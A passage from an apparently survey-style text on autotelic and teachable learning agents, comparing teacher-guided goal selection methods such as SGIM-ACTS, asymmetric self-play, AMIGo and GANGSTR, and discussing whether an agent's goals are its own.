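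They tested the idea on a simulated arm with one joint, holding a ball. Each movement consists of seven accelerations and their durations, or 14 numbers. The arm can throw the ball to a chosen distance and height. It can also place the ball at a chosen angle, which is harder because the arm must almost stop before letting go.

The arm can practise alone or learn from one of three simulated teachers. It can mimic a teacher, copying the movement with small variations, or emulate the teacher, looking for its own way to get the same result. This makes seven strategies in all. One teacher is good at throwing and the other two at placing. The arm reads two of the accelerations in one placing teacher's movements as their opposites. This imitates a common difficulty in robotics, where teacher and learner have different bodies.

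SGIM-ACTS divides the possible outcomes into regions and records its progress in each region with each strategy. The interest of a region $R$ under strategy $\sigma$ is

$$\text{interest}(R,\sigma) = \frac{\text{average recent progress in } R \text{ with } \sigma}{\kappa(\sigma)}$$

where $\kappa(\sigma)$ is the cost of the strategy. The researchers set it to 1 for practising alone and 2 for using a teacher, so a teacher has to bring more than twice the progress to be worth asking. In 95 per cent of episodes, the learner picks a region and a strategy together, with a probability proportional to how far their interest exceeds the lowest one. In the other 5 per cent it picks at random.

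The block-building arm could use the same rule to decide how to practise stacking:

| Strategy | Recent progress | Cost | Interest | Probability of choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practise alone | 0.12 | 1 | 0.12 | 33% |
| Emulate the teacher | 0.40 | 2 | 0.20 | 65% |
| Mimic the teacher | 0.08 | 2 | 0.04 | 2% |

In the ball experiment, each learner made 8,000 movements. SGIM-ACTS ended with smaller errors than learners that moved at random, practised only alone, or always used the same teacher in the same way. It rarely mimicked the teacher whose movements it misread, but it emulated both placing teachers equally often, since the misreading did not affect the results it saw. It seldom asked the throwing teacher about placing. Over time it practised alone more and concentrated on placing, the harder skill. The teachers were sets of stored demonstrations, so the experiment does not show how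 well the method works with people, who may be slow, inconsistent or tired of being asked.

SGIM-ACTS keeps the same selection rule throughout and can ignore every teacher. When it emulates, the teacher's demonstration supplies the target for that episode, but only after the learner has chosen to request one. SGIM-ACTS fails the test because it gains no new goals. The researchers defined the space of throws and placements in advance, and the teachers only help the arm reach more of it.

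Nguyen (2024), in *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks*, describes later learners that also choose, based on their progress, whether to explore single actions or break a task into parts. Nguyen reports that learners that choose when and whom to ask need fewer demonstrations and are less affected by poor ones.

### Working out the goal of a demonstration

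Children rarely copy a demonstration blindly. Sigaud and colleagues cite a study in which a tutor helped 30 children build a pyramid of blocks. None of the children simply matched the tutor's movements. They imitated only actions they could already perform fairly well, and used them to move on to the next step. To learn this way, an agent has to infer what the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

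Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, built such a learner for a simulated robot arm with three blocks and 35 possible goals. The learner considers how likely it would be to make the same moves itself under each goal. For a demonstration $d$ with actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ in states $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the probability of goal $g$ is

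$$P(g \mid d) \propto P(g)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi(a_i \mid s_i, g)$$

where $\pi$ is the learner's own goal-conditioned policy and $P(g)$ is the probability of the goal before the demonstration, normally the same for every goal.

Suppose the red and green blocks are together, the blue one is farther away, and the teacher wants blue next to green. If the teacher carries the blue block to the other two, the learner cannot tell whether the goal was "blue next to green" or "blue next to red". The learner might make that move itself with probability 0.5 under either goal, so the odds stay even. A better teacher carries the green block to the blue one, away from the red. If the learner would do this with probability 0.4 when the goal is "blue next to green" and 0.05 when it is "blue next to red", it can be 0.4/0.45, or 89 per cent, sure that the goal is "blue next to green".

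The researchers trained some teachers to give clear demonstrations. These "pedagogical" teachers tried to infer the goal from their own successful attempts and received an extra reward when they got it right. In deliberately ambiguous situations, ordinary teachers gave demonstrations that failed to distinguish between two goals 64 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for pedagogical teachers. Some learners, called "pragmatic", trained the same way on their own attempts. The table shows the results with 100 demonstrations per goal.

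| Teacher and learner | Inferred the right goal | Reached a given goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher, ordinary learner | 31% | 50% |
| Pedagogical teacher, ordinary learner | 50% | 63% |
| Ordinary teacher, pragmatic learner | 61% | 85% |
| Pedagogical teacher, pragmatic learner | 69% | 89% |

The learner's extra training helped more than the teacher's. With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, even a teacher and learner without the extra training inferred 75 per cent of goals and reached 93 per cent, so the extra training matters most when demonstrations are scarce, as they would be with a human teacher.

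This learner fails the test because it can't decline a goal. The teacher picks each goal and says whether the learner guessed it correctly, and the learner then always pursues the goal it inferred. But it could infer a goal without having to pursue it. The block-building arm could watch a demonstration, conclude that the goal was a pyramid, and add pyramids to its repertoire for later. It would need a different method to infer goals from an unlimited range, because the formula compares every candidate goal. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues suggest a separate network for this, although theirs inferred only 46 per cent of goals from 100 pedagogical demonstrations per goal.

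### Teachers that are programs

Automated teachers can adapt to a learner over millions of attempts, which no person could do. *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments* (Portelas, Colas and colleagues, 2019) introduces one, ALP-GMM, that changes only the learner's surroundings. The learner is a simulated walker that always earns its reward by moving forward efficiently, and ALP-GMM sets the height and spacing of the stumps in its path.

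After each track, ALP-GMM finds the most similar earlier track and takes the difference between their scores as the absolute learning progress. It fits a set of bell curves to the latest 250 tracks and their progress values, and draws new tracks mostly from the curves where progress is highest. It picks one track in five at random. After 20 million steps, two-legged walkers had mastered 40 per cent of the test tracks, compared with 18 per cent for walkers trained on random tracks. When the researchers allowed much higher stumps, which made more tracks impossible, the figures were 34 and 13 per cent. A larger four-legged walker learned nearly all the tracks either way, so a good teacher made little difference when most tracks were easy enough.

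ALP-GMM doesn't choose its student's goal, but the student has only one. A similar program could vary the number and shape of the blocks in front of the arm. This would pass the test if the agent controlling the arm adopted the new structures it found by chance as goals.

In asymmetric self-play, the teacher sets goals by acting. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, give one agent two separate "minds", Alice and Bob. Alice changes something in the environment and stops. Bob must then undo the change or, if the program resets the environment, repeat it. If Alice takes $t_A$ steps and Bob takes $t_B$, their rewards are

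$$R_A = \gamma \max(0,\, t_B - t_A), \qquad R_B = -\gamma\, t_B$$

where $\gamma$ is a scaling factor. If Alice pushes two blocks together in five steps and Bob needs 12 to separate them, Alice gets $7\gamma$. Alice gets nothing if Bob is as quick. The reward therefore favours changes that are quick for Alice and slow for Bob, which keeps the tasks just beyond Bob's ability.

*Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to a simulated robot arm with blocks. Alice got 5 points whenever Bob failed, and Bob then trained on a recording of Alice's movements. Bob learned to push, flip, lift and stack blocks this way, without training on those tasks directly. When the researchers removed the recordings, Bob could do none of their test tasks. Agents trained directly on the tasks, in an order the researchers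 had designed, never learned to lift or stack. Alice also set goals that the researchers had not listed, such as lifting several blocks at once.

Alice can set only goals that it has already reached. *Learning with AMIGo* (Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2020) removes this limit. Its teacher names a tile in a grid world, and the student has to change what is on that tile, for example by stepping on it or picking up a key. The teacher gains 0.7 if the student succeeds in $t^*$ or more steps, and loses 0.3 if the student succeeds sooner or fails. After ten successes in a row that each took more than $t^*$ steps, $t^*$ goes up by one.

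The student also had an outside task, such as finding a ball behind locked doors, and the teacher and student both received a reward when the student succeeded. On the three hardest tasks, AMIGo's average rewards were 0.54, 0.44 and 0.17, while the best of the other methods got 0.23 on one and zero on the other two. AMIGo's results varied widely between runs. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022) extends the method to goals stated in words.

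Neither Bob nor AMIGo's student can refuse a goal. If the teacher counts as part of the agent, the agent as a whole sets its own goals, but then it has no outside teacher.

| System | New goals? | Same rule? | Free to decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMAGINE's descriptions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SGIM-ACTS | No, outcomes fixed in advance | Yes | Yes |
| Inferring goals from demonstrations | Only among 35 fixed goals | No, the teacher picks | No |
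| ALP-GMM | No, one fixed reward | The student has no rule | No |
| Asymmetric self-play (Bob as learner) | No, any arrangement is already a possible goal | No, Alice picks | No |
| AMIGo (student as learner) | No, any tile is already a possible goal | No, the teacher picks | No |

Only the descriptions pass in full. The automated teachers are instead good at making a learner more competent at goals that it or its designer could already express.

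### A checklist for teachable agents

Sigaud and colleagues used studies of how children learn to list 19 properties that a teachable agent and its tutor should have. They checked three autotelic agents against this list: IMAGINE, DECSTR, and GANGSTR with its tutor. The right-hand column shows what all three lacked.

| Group | Properties | Missing from all three |
|---|---|---|
| Learning alone | Setting goals; open-ended learning; learning from few examples; building skills out of simpler ones | None |
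| Social awareness | Responding to social signals; proficient language; recognising when someone is teaching; learning by watching others | Recognising teaching; learning by watching; proficient language (basic in two) |
| Social inference | Modelling the tutor; internalisation; working out why the tutor chose a signal | Working out why the tutor chose a signal |
| The tutor | Regulating motivation; keeping the learner in its zone of proximal development; clear demonstrations; modelling the learner | Clear demonstrations |
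| Their exchange | Teaching through words and gestures; teaching through actions; a learner that asks questions or reports what it has understood; a learner that shows what it can do | Teaching through actions; asking and reporting |

GANGSTR lacks teaching through actions according to the paper's table, but has it according to the text. Other researchers had already built agents with most of the missing social skills, but those agents were poor at learning alone. Sigaud and colleagues concluded that even combining all these systems would not produce proficient language.

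Language models have since largely filled that gap. The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* generates its own tasks, reads a user's messages in ordinary language, and saves notes in a file that lasts between runs. The file gives it a simple way to internalise a user's suggestion, by storing it and returning to it later. Carta and colleagues' *HERAKLES* combines a language model with skills built from simpler ones. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues supplied clear demonstrations and a learner that trains itself to interpret them, but that learner isn't free to choose its goals.

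A language model could also be the tutor, but current ones tend to help too much. *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (2026) tested 17 models on teaching tasks and found that the habits of a good assistant can make a model a poor tutor. A tutor sometimes has to withhold an explanation and let the learner struggle instead of resolving a request quickly. Fifteen of the models scored lowest in the condition that the paper links to over-helpfulness. Such a tutor would finish the pyramid for the block-building arm instead of leaving the last block within its reach.

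An agent could have all 19 properties on the checklist and still pursue every goal it hears, because none of them is the ability to turn a tutor down. One property, regulating motivation, even works against refusal. In the pyramid study, it meant getting children to take up the tutor's goal in place of their own, keeping them on it, and stopping them from giving up. Outside the checklist, Sigaud and colleagues do say that a more realistic agent would weigh a tutor's goals against its own, and that different settings of this mechanism would give agents different "personalities", some more teachable than others.

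SGIM-ACTS already has part of the missing mechanism, since it compares how much it learns from a teacher with how much it learns alone. An agent could combine this with IMAGINE's way of learning goals from descriptions. The block-building arm would then add "pyramid" to its goals when it heard the word, ask for demonstrations if its own attempts stopped improving, and go back to stacking if the demonstrations did not help.

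## How much help does a teacher need to give?

GANGSTR, the block-building agent that immediately pursues a tutor's suggestions, can learn from a teacher who is almost always absent. In *Help Me Explore*, Akakzia, Serris and colleagues (2022) varied the teacher's presence from no training episodes to all of them. Guidance in one episode out of 500 was enough for the agent to master tall towers that it never discovered alone.

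### A teacher with a map

The simulated arm faces five blocks, which start each episode unstacked on the table. Like DECSTR, the agent describes a scene with three yes-or-no answers about closeness and stacking for each pair of blocks. Each goal is one complete set of answers. Five blocks make ten pairs, so a set has 30 answers and there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible sets. The arm can physically produce only about 70,000 of them.

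GANGSTR keeps a graph of the arrangements it has found. A link joins two arrangements if the arm can get from one to the other by moving a single block, and each link has an estimated success rate. This rate starts at 0.5 and moves one hundredth of the way towards 1 after each success, or towards 0 after each failure. The agent multiplies the rates to estimate its chances on a longer route. For example, a route with two moves rated 0.9 and one rated 0.5 has an estimate of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 41 per cent. The agent always takes the safest route in tests, but during training it sometimes takes a short one instead.

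The teacher is a program with a larger graph that maps possible arrangements of the blocks. The researchers made this map by simulating blocks that move one at a time between the columns of a grid and recording every resulting arrangement. The teacher also has a list of the arrangements the agent has found so far. It can compare the list with the map to find a known arrangement that is one move away from an unknown one. Akakzia and colleagues call the known arrangement a frontier goal and the unknown one a beyond goal.

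### From three blocks to four

Suppose the agent has learned to stack green on red and blue on green, but has never built a tower of four. One proposal could then work as follows.

1. The teacher finds that the tower of three is one move away from a tower with the yellow block on top, which is not on the agent's list. It proposes the tower of three.
2. The agent plans a route through its graph and builds the tower. If it failed here, the teacher would not propose anything further.
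3. The teacher proposes the tower of four. The arm tries to place the yellow block and knocks the tower over.
4. The program stores the two goals as a pair.
5. In a later episode without the teacher, the agent draws this pair from its store. It rebuilds the tower of three and tries the yellow block again.
6. One of these attempts succeeds, partly through the random variation in the arm's movements. The tower of four joins the agent's graph, and the agent learns from the attempt in the usual way.
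7. The teacher can now propose the tower of four as a frontier goal, with a tower of five beyond it.

The teacher points out which familiar arrangement of blocks is a good place to start exploring. It never moves a block or demonstrates anything.

### What one episode in 500 achieved

There were too many reachable arrangements to test them all, so the researchers defined 11 classes that people could easily describe. The classes included towers of two to five blocks, a pyramid of three, and combinations such as a pyramid beside a tower of two. In each evaluation, the agent received 24 goals from every class, 264 in all, and had to match all 30 answers. For each amount of guidance, the researchers trained five agents with different random seeds.

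Without a teacher, the agents failed on the complex classes for two reasons. They never discovered towers of four or five, and they could not learn to reliably build two separate towers of two, or a pyramid beside a tower, even though they sometimes produced them. They began to improve on these combinations only when the teacher started proposing them. The teacher therefore helped with goals the agents had already discovered as well as with new ones.

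Guidance in 0.1 per cent of episodes made a significant difference, and with 0.2 per cent the agents mastered all 11 classes. Agents guided in 5 or 20 per cent of episodes learned faster than those guided constantly. With 20 per cent of episodes guided, the teacher had nothing left to propose after about 30 per cent of the training, and the agents continued alone.

### Practising after the teacher has gone

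The figure of 0.2 per cent greatly understates the teacher's influence because it counts only the episodes in which the teacher is present. In the other episodes, the agent chooses with equal probability between rehearsing a stored pair and pursuing an arrangement it has already discovered. As long as the store contains pairs, the teacher's proposals therefore determine what the agent practises in about half of all episodes.

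This rehearsal is a simple form of internalisation, and it matters most when guidance is rare. Agents without rehearsal struggled to master the test goals with 0.2 per cent guidance. With 20 per cent guidance they succeeded, but more slowly than agents that rehearsed.

*Teaching Predicate-based Autotelic Agents*, a doctoral thesis (Akakzia, 2022), measured how much rehearsal reduces the teacher's work. In a later version of the experiment, the teacher proposed beyond goals about 6,500 times to agents that forgot their failures and 950 to 1,900 times to agents that remembered them, depending on how they rehearsed. The best version remembered only the beyond goal and chose its own arrangement to start from. It discovered about 5,800 arrangements, compared with 4,200 to 4,400 for the others. Following the teacher's exact route apparently limited what the agents found along the way.

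The agent's graph was just as important. Agents without it had to attempt the final goal directly, and the full agent did more than 45 per cent better than them at the same level of guidance. Most of this benefit came from the last few steps. Planning one intermediate arrangement improved performance by 25 per cent, and planning two worked as well on average as planning the whole route, though less consistently.

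GANGSTR also treats blocks as interchangeable. Its neural network applies the same calculations to every block, and its graph pools results from moves that differ only in which blocks they involve. Five blocks can be relabelled in 120 ways, so what the agent learns about one tower of four also applies to towers in every other order of colours. This probably explains much of why so few proposals were enough, since an agent that had to learn each tower separately would need far more help.

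### Could a better selection rule replace the teacher?

The agents normally chose goals at random from the arrangements they had discovered, so Akakzia and colleagues tested whether a more careful choice would make the teacher unnecessary. One rule favoured classes of goals with high learning progress. The researchers gave it an unusual advantage by using the 11 test classes as its categories. Agents using it did better than those choosing at random but still did not master everything. A second rule, which trained three networks to estimate the value of each goal and favoured goals where their estimates differed, did no better than random choice. Agents with 0.2 per cent guidance outperformed both.

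For example, once the agent can build the tower of three every time, its learning progress on that goal is zero and there should be little disagreement between the networks about it. Both rules then choose other goals. But a tower of three is the only starting point from which adding one block makes a tower of four, so a goal that is useless as practice can still be the best place to start exploring.

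Both rules choose only among goals that the agent has already discovered, so the comparison was not a very hard test. Akakzia's thesis adds agents that return to a known arrangement and then act randomly, much as Go-Explore does. One version returned to rarely visited arrangements, another to those with high learning progress, and a third to arrangements picked at random. All three found a few towers of three but none of the harder structures, and did worse than agents with a teacher.

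These results show that knowing which goals are one move away helps an agent, but not that this information has to come from a teacher. An agent that could imagine new goals, as IMAGINE does by swapping words, might work out for itself that a tower of three can become a tower of four, though neither study tested this.

### What the teacher had to know

The teacher in the first experiment had a complete map of the arrangements the agent might be able to build and a perfect record of those it had built. A person teaching a robot in a kitchen has neither, and so might propose something impossible or assume that the robot can repeat something it once did by luck. Akakzia acknowledges that the program has this last problem too, because the program counts an arrangement as known after a single success.

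The designers had also fixed in advance the language of goals that the teacher and the agent shared, so the teacher could show the agent new goals within that language but could not extend it. For example, it could propose a tower the agent had never seen, but it could not propose moving all the blocks to the left edge of the table, because none of the 30 answers records where a block is on the table.

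Help Me Explore only partly passes the test for widening an agent's repertoire without fixing its objectives. A stored proposal becomes a new option when the agent practises alone, but the agent cannot decline a proposal when the teacher makes it. The experiment measures how often a teacher needs to choose goals for the agent, not how little an adviser needs to say to an agent that is free to ignore the advice.

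### When the agent asks for help

In Akakzia's later version, the agent decides when to call the teacher, based on its average learning progress over all the goals it knows. The probability of asking is

$$f = e^{-\beta \times \text{average learning progress}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how far progress must fall before the agent asks. With $\beta = 50$, the agent asks in 8 per cent of episodes when its average progress is 0.05 and in 61 per cent when it is 0.01. If it is making no progress at all, it always asks.

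This teacher had a much smaller map of 321 arrangements. It contained only the steps towards a single tower of five: one arrangement with no stack, 20 towers of two, 60 of three, 120 of four and 120 of five. The agent had five extra yes-or-no answers, one for each block, recording whether that block was on the table. The test used 200 goals from ten classes, again with five seeds per condition.

| How readily the agent asks | Episodes with the teacher | Success on test goals | Share of the 321 arrangements found |
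|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 75% | 10% |
| β = 200 | 0.001% | 72% | 10% |
| β = 100 | 0.5% | 87% | 66% |
| β = 50 | 7% | 93% | 97% |
| β = 20 | 52% | 92% | 99% |
| Always | 100% | 81% | 22% |

A small amount of guidance again helped a great deal, and raising it from 7 per cent to more than half of the possible amount brought no further gain. But the best amount was higher than in the first experiment, where 0.2 per cent had been enough for agents to master every class. Here, agents with 0.5 per cent guidance had found only two thirds of the teacher's arrangements by the end. The experiments differed in the teacher's map, the agent's network and the timing of help, so we cannot tell which difference mattered.

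Sigaud and colleagues interpret the first experiment as evidence that a moderate amount of guidance works best, and compare this with education researchers' findings on guided play. The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the agents with constant guidance, whose success rate fell to 81 per cent, also had a different teacher. Its map had 12,666 arrangements instead of 321, because constant guidance did not work with the small map. These agents found 36 per cent of the arrangements on the large map, more than any other group, and their lower score may partly reflect time spent on arrangements that were not in the test. The first experiment is better evidence against constant guidance, though the advantage of 5 and 20 per cent guidance there was in the speed of learning.

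Letting the agent choose when to ask for help made little difference to the final result. Agents that called the teacher at fixed random rates, with 6.5 to 9.5 per cent of episodes guided, succeeded on 91 or 92 per cent of test goals. The agent that chose for itself scored 93 per cent, a difference well within the variation between runs. It reached slightly more "beyond" goals per "frontier" goal, which suggests that it timed its requests somewhat better.

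Averaging progress over all known goals may be part of the problem. Akakzia notes that the average becomes less accurate as the number of goals grows. Suppose an agent knows 1,000 goals, and its competence has risen by 0.5 on ten of them and stayed the same on the rest. Its average progress is only 0.005, so with $\beta = 50$ the agent would ask for help in 78 per cent of episodes even though it is learning ten goals quickly.

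### Tasks that need more outside goals, or none

Other experiments in the thesis show that how much guidance an agent needs depends on the task. In simulated mazes, an agent without a teacher could stay stuck in the first room. When the teacher proposed goals in 1 per cent of episodes, the agent got through the bottleneck, and in two of the mazes 10 per cent was enough for it to master every location. In the hardest maze, agents with 1 per cent guidance eventually discovered about as many areas as agents given more, but did not learn to reach them all reliably. These agents did not rehearse the teacher's proposals.

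In three robot tasks, the simulator drew outside goals at random from the full range of possible goals, regardless of what the agent could already do. The table shows the agent's success on goals from that same range for different shares of outside goals in training.

| Task | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a block to a point on the table or in the air | 63% | 74% | 83% | 89% | 99% | 99% |
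| Move and turn an egg-shaped object in a robot hand | 93% | 87% | 97% | 92% | 99% | 97% |
| Turn a block in a robot hand | 53% | 50% | 51% | 53% | 63% | 67% |

In the first and third tasks, agents did best when at least half of their goals came from outside, and constant guidance did no apparent harm. Almost any finger movement moves and turns the egg, so agents found enough varied goals by themselves. In a fourth task, moving the fingertips to set positions, outside goals raised success on the test but reduced the variety of the agents' discoveries.

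The tests favour outside goals because agents that trained on them were practising for the test. But the results also suggest that the value of a proposed goal depends on what other goals it leads to. A single hint about a tower of four leads the agent to a whole class of towers and then to towers of five. A random point in the air is one of countless targets, and the agent needs many of them to learn the full range.

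### Sparse help from language models and people

Research in 2026 on other kinds of teaching also reports learners that need less help over time, but measures help in different units. In *ESI* (2026), a teacher can take over from a vision-language-action model that is controlling a robot. The teacher executed 19.3 per cent of the steps in the baseline and 11.1 per cent in the improved system, which also completed more tasks. On the 41 tasks that both systems finished, the teacher's steps fell from 79 per episode to 30. Because this teacher acts in the learner's place, its share of steps cannot be compared with the share of episodes in which a teacher suggests a goal.

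*VH-GPO* (2026) distinguishes how often a teacher intervenes from how long the teacher stays, which the figures for Help Me Explore do not. The method trains a language-model agent on a teacher's recovery from a mistake, but only up to a point from which the agent can finish the task. It kept on average 61 per cent of each recovery in a simulated household and 35 per cent in a simulated online shop, though these averages come from only 18 and ten recoveries respectively. The method does not reduce the teacher's work, because the teacher has to complete each recovery before the program can shorten it.

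*AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) finds that language-model tutors tend to help too much. In its experiments, a teacher model reads a student's reasoning piece by piece, and after each piece it can wait or make its one permitted intervention. The researchers already know whether the student would have reached the right answer alone, so they can count unnecessary interventions separately from useful ones. Help Me Explore avoids excess help by fixing the teacher's share of episodes or letting the agent ask for help. If a language model decided when to help instead, it could give much more guidance than the learner needs.

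Human teachers adjust their help to the situation. *FLUID* (2026) analyses recordings of people guiding others through practical tasks, such as making coffee. When learners set their own pace, instructors made a necessary intervention after 12.9 per cent of completed steps and did not intervene at all after 69.6 per cent. When instructors led the session, they made necessary interventions after 65.9 per cent. These learners were people with a task to finish, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a robot should receive new goals, but they suggest that no single rate of guidance suits every setting.

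None of these four studies varies how often a teacher proposes goals to an autotelic agent, so none repeats the GANGSTR experiment. Akakzia's thesis partly repeats it and confirms that occasional proposals can greatly increase what the agent learns. But Akakzia was also the original paper's first author, and the thesis uses the same kind of block world and does not reproduce the figure of 0.2 per cent.

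Even a small percentage of training can mean a lot of work for a person. In the thesis, 0.5 per cent came to 1,200 episodes. At half a minute per episode, a human teacher would spend ten hours proposing goals and have to specify 35 answers for each one. Akakzia suggests letting the teacher give an instruction such as "build a pyramid" instead. The agent could then generate several arrangements that fit the words, as DECSTR does, and choose one.

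## Are the goals the agent's own if its designer fixed how it picks them?

Even when GANGSTR practised without its teacher, it drew its goals by a rule that its designers had written. Most of the agents described so far work this way, which invites an objection to calling their goals their own:

1. The agent's goals change from one attempt to the next.
2. A fixed rule picks them.
3. The designer wrote that rule to serve the designer's purpose.
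4. So the agent really has a single objective, and it came from outside.

MAGELLAN, which picks goals by predicted learning progress, fits the first three steps well. Gaven and colleagues state their aim as a formula:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim U(G)}[C_\pi(g)]$$

Here $C_\pi(g)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ succeeds at goal $g$, and $U(G)$ means that every goal in the set $G$ counts equally, so $J$ is the agent's average success over $G$. The agent's designers define the best selection rule as the one that leads to the highest $J$ when the training budget runs out. Nobody can compute that rule, so they use learning progress as a substitute. The agent may practise growing a carrot in one episode and a lion in the next, but its designers wanted it to practise both in order to raise its average success.

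The fourth step does not follow, however. $J$ is the designers' objective, and the agent never calculates it when it picks a goal. The agent chooses goals by learning progress, which can lead to a lower average than another rule would. $J$ also gives little weight to carnivores, which the researchers treated as the hardest and most telling part of the Little-Zoo test. In that test, 80 per cent of the goals were impossible and 0.1 per cent involved carnivores, so an agent that mastered every possible goal would score 0.200 and one that never grew a carnivore could still score 0.199.

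The word "objective" is also ambiguous. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) notes that reinforcement learning researchers use "goal" both for maximising total reward and for particular accomplishments, such as grasping a spoon. An agent with the single goal of maximising reward can therefore have thousands of particular goals. That leaves the narrower objection that the agent did not choose the rule it uses to pick them.

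### Where does the agent end?

Agent57 is a game-playing algorithm that picks its own mixture of rewards. Colas and colleagues consider it autotelic if the picking mechanism counts as part of the agent. Counting it that way doesn't change the program's code, choices or scores.

Conversely, if we count MAGELLAN's goal selector as a separate program, the rest is an instruction-following agent with an automated teacher. Which label applies depends on what an observer counts as part of the agent, so the label cannot settle whether the goals are the agent's own.

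Biology offers no obvious line between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation either. The usual diagram of reinforcement learning shows rewards coming from the environment, but Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that an animal's reward signals all come from inside its body. Even the reward from food depends on the animal's hunger, and monkeys that work for hours on a mechanical puzzle without being given anything for it still need a puzzle from their environment. Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic motivation cannot be separated by what is inside or outside the animal.

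### What a stricter definition could require

A better test would be how much the agent's way of choosing its own experience can change. The survey's general procedure lets an agent update both its goal representations and its rule for selecting goals, but few agents update both.

| What experience can change | Example | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The current goal | MAGELLAN | The set of goals and the formula for choosing |
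| The language of goals | IMAGINE, which learns sentences from its teacher | The word-swapping rule and the way it picks a sentence |
| The selection rule | Absolute Zero, which trains the model that sets its problems | The reward for setting problems |
| The standard for revising the rule | None of these agents | |

MAGELLAN belongs in the first row because experience changes its estimates, and therefore its choices, but not the formula that turns estimates into choices. The language-model agents on the simulated island are harder to place. One of them wrote itself a note not to try climbing, so it changed how it chose activities, though its model's weights and its instructions stayed the same.

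An agent in the last row would still need a procedure for revising its standard. That procedure would have to come from a designer, from training or from chance, so the same objection would apply to the procedure. No finite learner, human or machine, could pass a test that required it to have created every level itself. The number of levels that experience can change is a more useful measure, because it differs from one agent to another and researchers can check it.

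### The reply from evolution

Evolution shaped human curiosity, yet we still regard a curious child's projects as the child's own. By the same reasoning, a machine's goals can be its own even if its designer fixed how it picks them.

Singh and colleagues turned this comparison into experiments with two nested searches. The outer search plays the part of evolution and looks for a reward function. The inner one is an agent's lifetime of learning with that reward. The best reward function is

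$$r^* = \arg\max_r \mathbb{E}[F(h)]$$

where $h$ is the history of a lifetime spent learning with reward $r$ in a randomly drawn environment, and $F$ scores that history for fitness.

In one experiment, the agent lived in a small grid with three dead-end corridors and looked for a worm at the end of one of them. It could see the worm only when it was on the same square. After it ate, a new worm appeared at the end of another corridor. Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The researchers searched for the best mix of a reward for eating and a reward for doing something the agent had not done recently, and found

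$$r = 0.147 \times \text{ate} + 0.989 \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

where "ate" is 1 just after a meal and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. If it repeats an action at once, the second term is 0. If it waits ten steps, the term is 0.89, about six times the reward for eating.

| Reward | Worms eaten on average |
|---|---|
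| For eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| The best mix | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating got stuck because it expected food where it had eaten before. In the other experiment, food was inside boxes, and in one version none appeared during the first half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized the agent less for opening a box while hungry than for being hungry in other ways. The agent therefore "played" with the boxes while they were empty and could already use them when food arrived.

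These results count against the fourth step of the objection. The outer search scored agents only by how much food they ate, but the agents that ate the most were also rewarded for something else. A limited learner may serve its designer's purpose better if it does not pursue that purpose directly. Singh and colleagues place intrinsic and extrinsic motivation at opposite ends of a scale of how directly a behaviour contributes to fitness. Even sex does not guarantee reproductive success, and play is linked to it less directly.

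The comparison has limits. The researchers designed their search by defining fitness, and they included the reward for neglected actions because they expected it to help the agent explore. Evolution has no purpose, and it cannot change a living person's drives, whereas a designer can inspect a robot's selection rule and quickly replace it. People can also reject a drive as a reason to act. Someone can decide that curiosity about a neighbour is no reason to read the neighbour's letters, but MAGELLAN cannot decide that learning progress is a bad reason to practise something.

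The reply therefore shows that a goal isn't someone else's just because it came from outside the agent. But a person's claim to their goals may also depend on being able to revise them and on not being under someone else's control. Most agents in this field can't revise their goals, and all of them are under someone else's control.

### Why a utility function always fits

The objection also assumes that a single objective can describe the agent. In one sense it can, because almost any behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a recipe for a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, in which the agent receives +1 when it does what the policy prescribes and −1 when it does anything else. The recipe also covers an agent that changes its goals every episode, if the "state" includes everything that has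 happened so far and any random numbers the agent has drawn.

The resulting description cannot predict or explain anything, because we would need to know what the agent will do before we could write the utility function. It would fit a robot that obeys every order just as well as it fits one that chooses its own goals. A utility function is informative only if it is simpler than the behaviour it describes.

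### What a step-by-step reward cannot express

One natural restriction is to use a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer can convey to an agent with such a reward. A task could be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

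One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the agent may pick any of the four directions but must then keep to it. A smaller case shows why this fails. Suppose a robot visits two tables in turn and can push or lift a block at each. Its task is to do one of each, in either order. Let $p_1$ and $l_1$ be the rewards for pushing and lifting at the first table, and $p_2$ and $l_2$ those at the second. The totals for the two acceptable plans are $p_1 + l_2$ and $l_1 + p_2$, and those for the two unacceptable plans are $p_1 + p_2$ and $l_1 + l_2$. But

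$$(p_1 + l_2) + (l_1 + p_2) = (p_1 + p_2) + (l_1 + l_2)$$

If both acceptable plans earned more than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no choice of rewards can make exactly the two acceptable plans best. Discounting does not change this, because it only multiplies the second table's rewards by a constant.

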